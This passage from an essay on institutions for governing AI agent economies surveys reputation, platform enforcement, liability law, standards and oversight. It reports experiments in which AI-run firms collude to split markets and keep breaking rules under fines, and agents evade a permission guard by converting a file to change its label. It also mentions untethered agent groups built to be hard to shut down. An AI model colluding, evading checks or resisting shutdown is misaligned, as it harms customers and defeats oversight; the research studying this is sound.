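A good reputation could replace the fine if it were worth 20 in future business, because an owner who started again with a new agent would lose it. That works only if customers treat new agents worse than established ones. A marketplace could also demand a deposit of 20 from every new agent, but both methods burden honest newcomers.

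If an owner replaces an agent's model or rewrites its instructions but keeps its name, a record of 500 honest sales predicts little about the next sale. When a marketplace expels an agent for cheating, an owner with a hundred agents loses only one, so the penalty has to apply to all of an owner's agents.

Törnberg concludes that accountability has to rest with identifiable human or organisational operators, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it used. That seems right, but it leaves open who would find the operators and hold them to account.

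### Platforms that police their own agents

A marketplace can see its agents' trades, hold their money and shut them out, so it could enforce rules without waiting for a court. *Institutional AI* sets out the most detailed version of this idea. It borrows a distinction from Ostrom and her colleague Sue Crawford between norms, which define what people should do, and rules, which also specify the consequences if they don't.

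The operator publishes every status an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the evidence that changes an agent's status. One program checks public data for that evidence. Another can apply only the published penalties, and it records each one in a permanent log. Agents that behave well can regain their active status.

The same team tested the system on collusion in a second *Institutional AI* paper. Two AI-run firms each decided how much to make of two products, whose prices fell as output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules.

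| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of runs | 71% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44% | 69% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 6% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The penalties worked much better, but the firms kept breaking the rules. The system issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no warning, fine or suspension. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%.

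The result probably overstates how well this would work in a real market. The system watched for some of the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could improve their scores by avoiding those signs. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that was fines, so it is unclear how much customers would have gained. Above all, there were only two firms, and neither could leave and return under a new name.

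Enforcement also depends on which records the enforcer trusts. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had an AI agent handle a confidential file that it needed permission to send to another organisation. One automatic guard checked the file's current label, which the agent could change by converting the file to another form. In 96 runs designed to expose this weakness, the guard let through 22 violations, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2. A guard that checked the original permission let through none.

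In that experiment, a detailed written rule also prevented every violation in 384 runs. It may have worked better than the ban on collusion because agents gave up little by obeying it. An agent that asked for approval still earned 9, compared with 10 for breaking the rule.

A platform can enforce limits only on the agents that use it. Baronchelli thinks the likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A platform may also gain from the conduct it is supposed to stop. If it takes 10% of each sale, and colluding sellers raise a price from $10 to $12 without losing customers, its income per sale rises from $1 to $1.20.

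### Developers who coordinate before release

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that AI developers should make their systems compatible before releasing them. Otherwise the systems may have different ideas of a fair deal, as people from different cultures do. In one experiment he cites, one person proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers ranged from 42% to 48% among Western students and from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. If one agent had learned to offer 25% and another had learned to refuse anything below 40%, both would get nothing.

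Developers could agree on shared training environments or common guidelines for high-stakes bargaining, or they could build one system together. Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree now than their AIs would be later, because the developers don't yet know which rules would favour them. Like a rule to drive on the left, an agreement on compatible features would need little enforcement, because a developer that ignored it would mostly hurt its own agents.

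But that holds only when the agents gain by matching. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer who trains its agents to exploit others profits from everyone else's restraint. Even when matching is enough, Torges expects trouble in a close race, where each developer commits to a design before seeing its rivals' choices. Competition law may also limit what companies can agree to. A pact among a few large developers also would not bind someone who downloads a model and retrains it.

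### States that make owners pay

A state can require owners to pay for the harm their agents cause, which gives them a reason to restrain those agents. Suppose an agent will do $100 of damage unless its owner spends $30 on safeguards. An owner who must pay for the damage will buy the safeguards, but an owner with only $20 to lose won't. States might therefore also require insurance or a licence, as they do for drivers.

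Arbel and colleagues are among the main advocates of basing such a system on identity. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, scholars disagree about whether users or developers should pay and whether victims should have to prove carelessness, but every answer depends on somebody being able to tell which agent did the damage.

*Law-Following AI* proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, refuse to break important laws even when their principals ask them to. This would prevent some harm that no fine could repair afterward. It would not stop the three rewriting agents from fighting over a server they all had permission to use, unless their sabotage were a crime.

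A state would find it hardest to enforce limits on agents that have no owner it can reach. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent untethered when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable party. She quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* warns that a group of such agents could run on several companies' models and dozens of cloud services, which would make the group extremely hard to shut down. Its author has met people who intend to release such groups on purpose.

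A state could act against the companies that supply these agents with computing power and payment services. States would need to cooperate across borders, since the agents could move to a country with less oversight.

### Rules built into the economy that agents use

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at Google DeepMind propose putting rules into the systems that agents use to identify themselves, trade and pay. They call the markets where agents deal with one another a sandbox economy, and they describe it along two dimensions. One is whether somebody designed it or it emerged by itself. The other is its permeability, meaning how easily events inside can affect the human economy and the reverse. These examples illustrate the four combinations:

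| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market with play money | A marketplace where registered agents spend real money under set rules |
| **Emerged by itself** | Agents trading tokens that nobody can exchange for cash | Agents shopping and trading across the open internet |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a permeable agent economy to emerge by itself unless people change course. A crash among agents could then spread to everyone else, as the 2010 flash crash spread from futures to shares.

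One proposal for making a designed economy safer is to give agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Agents would also carry digital credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a certificate that a seller had completed 500 orders, and a buyer's agent could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace. Regulators could cancel a bad agent's credentials, and might ban trade with unregistered agents.

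Some of these tools work against each other. One proposed type of identity suits disposable agents because it needs no registration, but disposable agents are the hardest to punish. Another proposal would let agents prove facts about themselves without letting observers link their transactions. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to build up a record of an agent's behavior. A registrar could keep the owner's name secret unless a court asked for it, though agents would then have to trust the registrar.

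The main obstacle is getting everyone to join. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single party controls how permeable the agent economy is, so sealing it off is a collective action problem. If a strict marketplace adds 3% to the price of each trade and an open one adds nothing, an owner who uses the open one saves money and still benefits from the stability that others pay for. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles.

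### Törnberg's seven principles

Any enforcer will need rules for its own work as well as for the agents. In November 2026, Törnberg proposed seven principles for AI institutions, using scientific research by AI agents as his example.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example in science |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents use shared resources without adding to them | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
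| Accountable authority, open to challenge | Those in charge become biased or serve one side | Editors keep their role by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One decision mixes conflicting aims | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, and others judge its importance |
| Independent views | Copies of a model share mistakes | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
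| Criticism and correction | Later work builds on early errors | Journals reward replications and revise their records |
| Human direction | A capable group pursues the wrong goals | People set the goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Rules have effects that nobody intended | Researchers compare similar groups of agents under different rules |

Ostrom drew her principles from communities that had lasted for generations, while Törnberg draws his from theories about human institutions and presents them as hypotheses to test on AI agents. He runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that uses five of his principles and holds operators responsible for their agents.

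The principles can also conflict. Public records help people hold agents to account, but Törnberg warns that transparency can also help agents coordinate without permission. Rewarding reviewers may lead them to write many careless reviews or agree to approve each other's work.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Several technical standards now cover parts of the problem. According to *Registering the Machine*, the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Google and Coinbase collaborated on ERC-8004, a 2025 standard for three registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An owner can register under a pseudonym and then register again, so the registries are not the comprehensive framework for accountability that the paper describes.

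AI Frontiers proposes that each agent also carry a profile listing its provider, the models it uses and the tests it has undergone. It recommends that payments include proof of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, does something similar with digitally signed instructions from the user. A signature can show that a user authorised an agent to buy a ticket for up to $200, but not whether the sellers' agents had fixed the price.

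The law mostly treats agents as tools whose users or makers are responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounts, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who made, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. New European Union rules make producers liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injuries and damage to people's property or data, so they wouldn't help a business whose only loss was a contract.

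Governments disagree about whether agents should ever be legally responsible for their own actions. Pearson reports that legislators in several American states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting agents own and run companies and bear responsibility for them. An agent that owned a company would have money to lose. But unless the law required the company to hold enough capital, the agent's owner could use it to avoid paying for damage the agent caused.

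On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its main steps are for each company to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor test them, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press).

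Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and said about ten people would join a committee to oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord left open the possibility of making its steps law later.

Outside auditors could catch failures like the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, and companies aren't fined for ignoring a moral obligation. The steps also concern each company's control of its own systems, so they don't settle what happens when one company's agent harms another's customer. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only strong liability,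 regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### Who guards the enforcer?

An enforcer that can freeze accounts can also ruin an innocent business. Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight, in which AI monitors flag suspicious trades, other automated systems put temporary holds on them, and people review the hardest cases. Suppose agents make a million trades a day, of which 10 are fraudulent. If the monitors catch all 10 but wrongly flag one honest trade in a thousand, they will flag about 1,010 trades, 99% of them honest. The holds would need to be short, and somebody would have to compensate traders who lost money because of them.

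*Institutional AI* proposes publishing the rules and penalties in advance, which would let outsiders check whether the enforcer had followed them but wouldn't protect anyone from a bad rule. Törnberg therefore wants appeals to go to people or agents independent of the original decision. An appeals body would also need some protection against false reports from rivals.

Splitting the enforcer's powers among several institutions would help too. Baronchelli takes markets as a model because different institutions there hold different powers. For example, a marketplace might detect breaches and freeze money for a day, while only a regulator could ban an owner and a court could overrule both. This would be slower than giving one platform all the power, but a platform that wanted to hurt a competitor could do less damage.

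Auditors also need oversight. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. An auditor who sees how a company's agents negotiate also learns information that the company's rivals would pay for, much as arms inspectors learn details that would help an enemy attack the bases they visit.

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that as long as people bear the consequences, they should have a say in the values built into the institutions that govern AI agents, even if AI systems eventually run those institutions.

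### When many agents cause one harm

Suppose 5,000 people each ask an agent to find an appointment at a small clinic, and every agent checks the booking page every ten seconds. The page receives 500 requests a second and stops working for a day, which costs the clinic $20,000. Each owner's share is $4. None of the agents would have caused trouble alone, and suing each owner would cost the clinic far more than $4.

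Joint and several liability would let the clinic collect the whole $20,000 from one owner, who could then try to recover $4 from each of the other 4,999. That seems unfair to an owner whose agent did so little. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law treats a company. This could suit agents that divide a job among themselves, as OpenAI's did in July, but not the clinic's visitors, whose agents never communicated and have no shared funds.

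In 1980 California's supreme court heard the case of a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She couldn't tell which company had made it, so the court let her claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A court could similarly divide the clinic's loss according to how many requests each owner's agent sent, but the clinic would need reliable logs and a way to identify the owners.

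A compensation fund would avoid the need to identify every owner. If agents paid one cent for every thousand requests, the clinic's visitors would together pay $432 a day into the fund. The fee would also encourage owners to have their agents check less often.

Redress is harder to get when the harm is spread over many victims. If pricing agents add $3 to each of 200,000 customers' bills, the total loss is $600,000, but nobody will go to court over $3. The customers could sue as a group, or a competition regulator could take up the case, but only if somebody noticed the overcharge. The customers might not notice, just as the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market didn't notice their disadvantage.

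Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by many agents at once can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. On a single marketplace, the operator may be able to refund the victim. When the agents belong to hundreds of owners on several marketplaces, the victim may have to persuade a court or regulator to gather records from all of them, possibly in more than one country.
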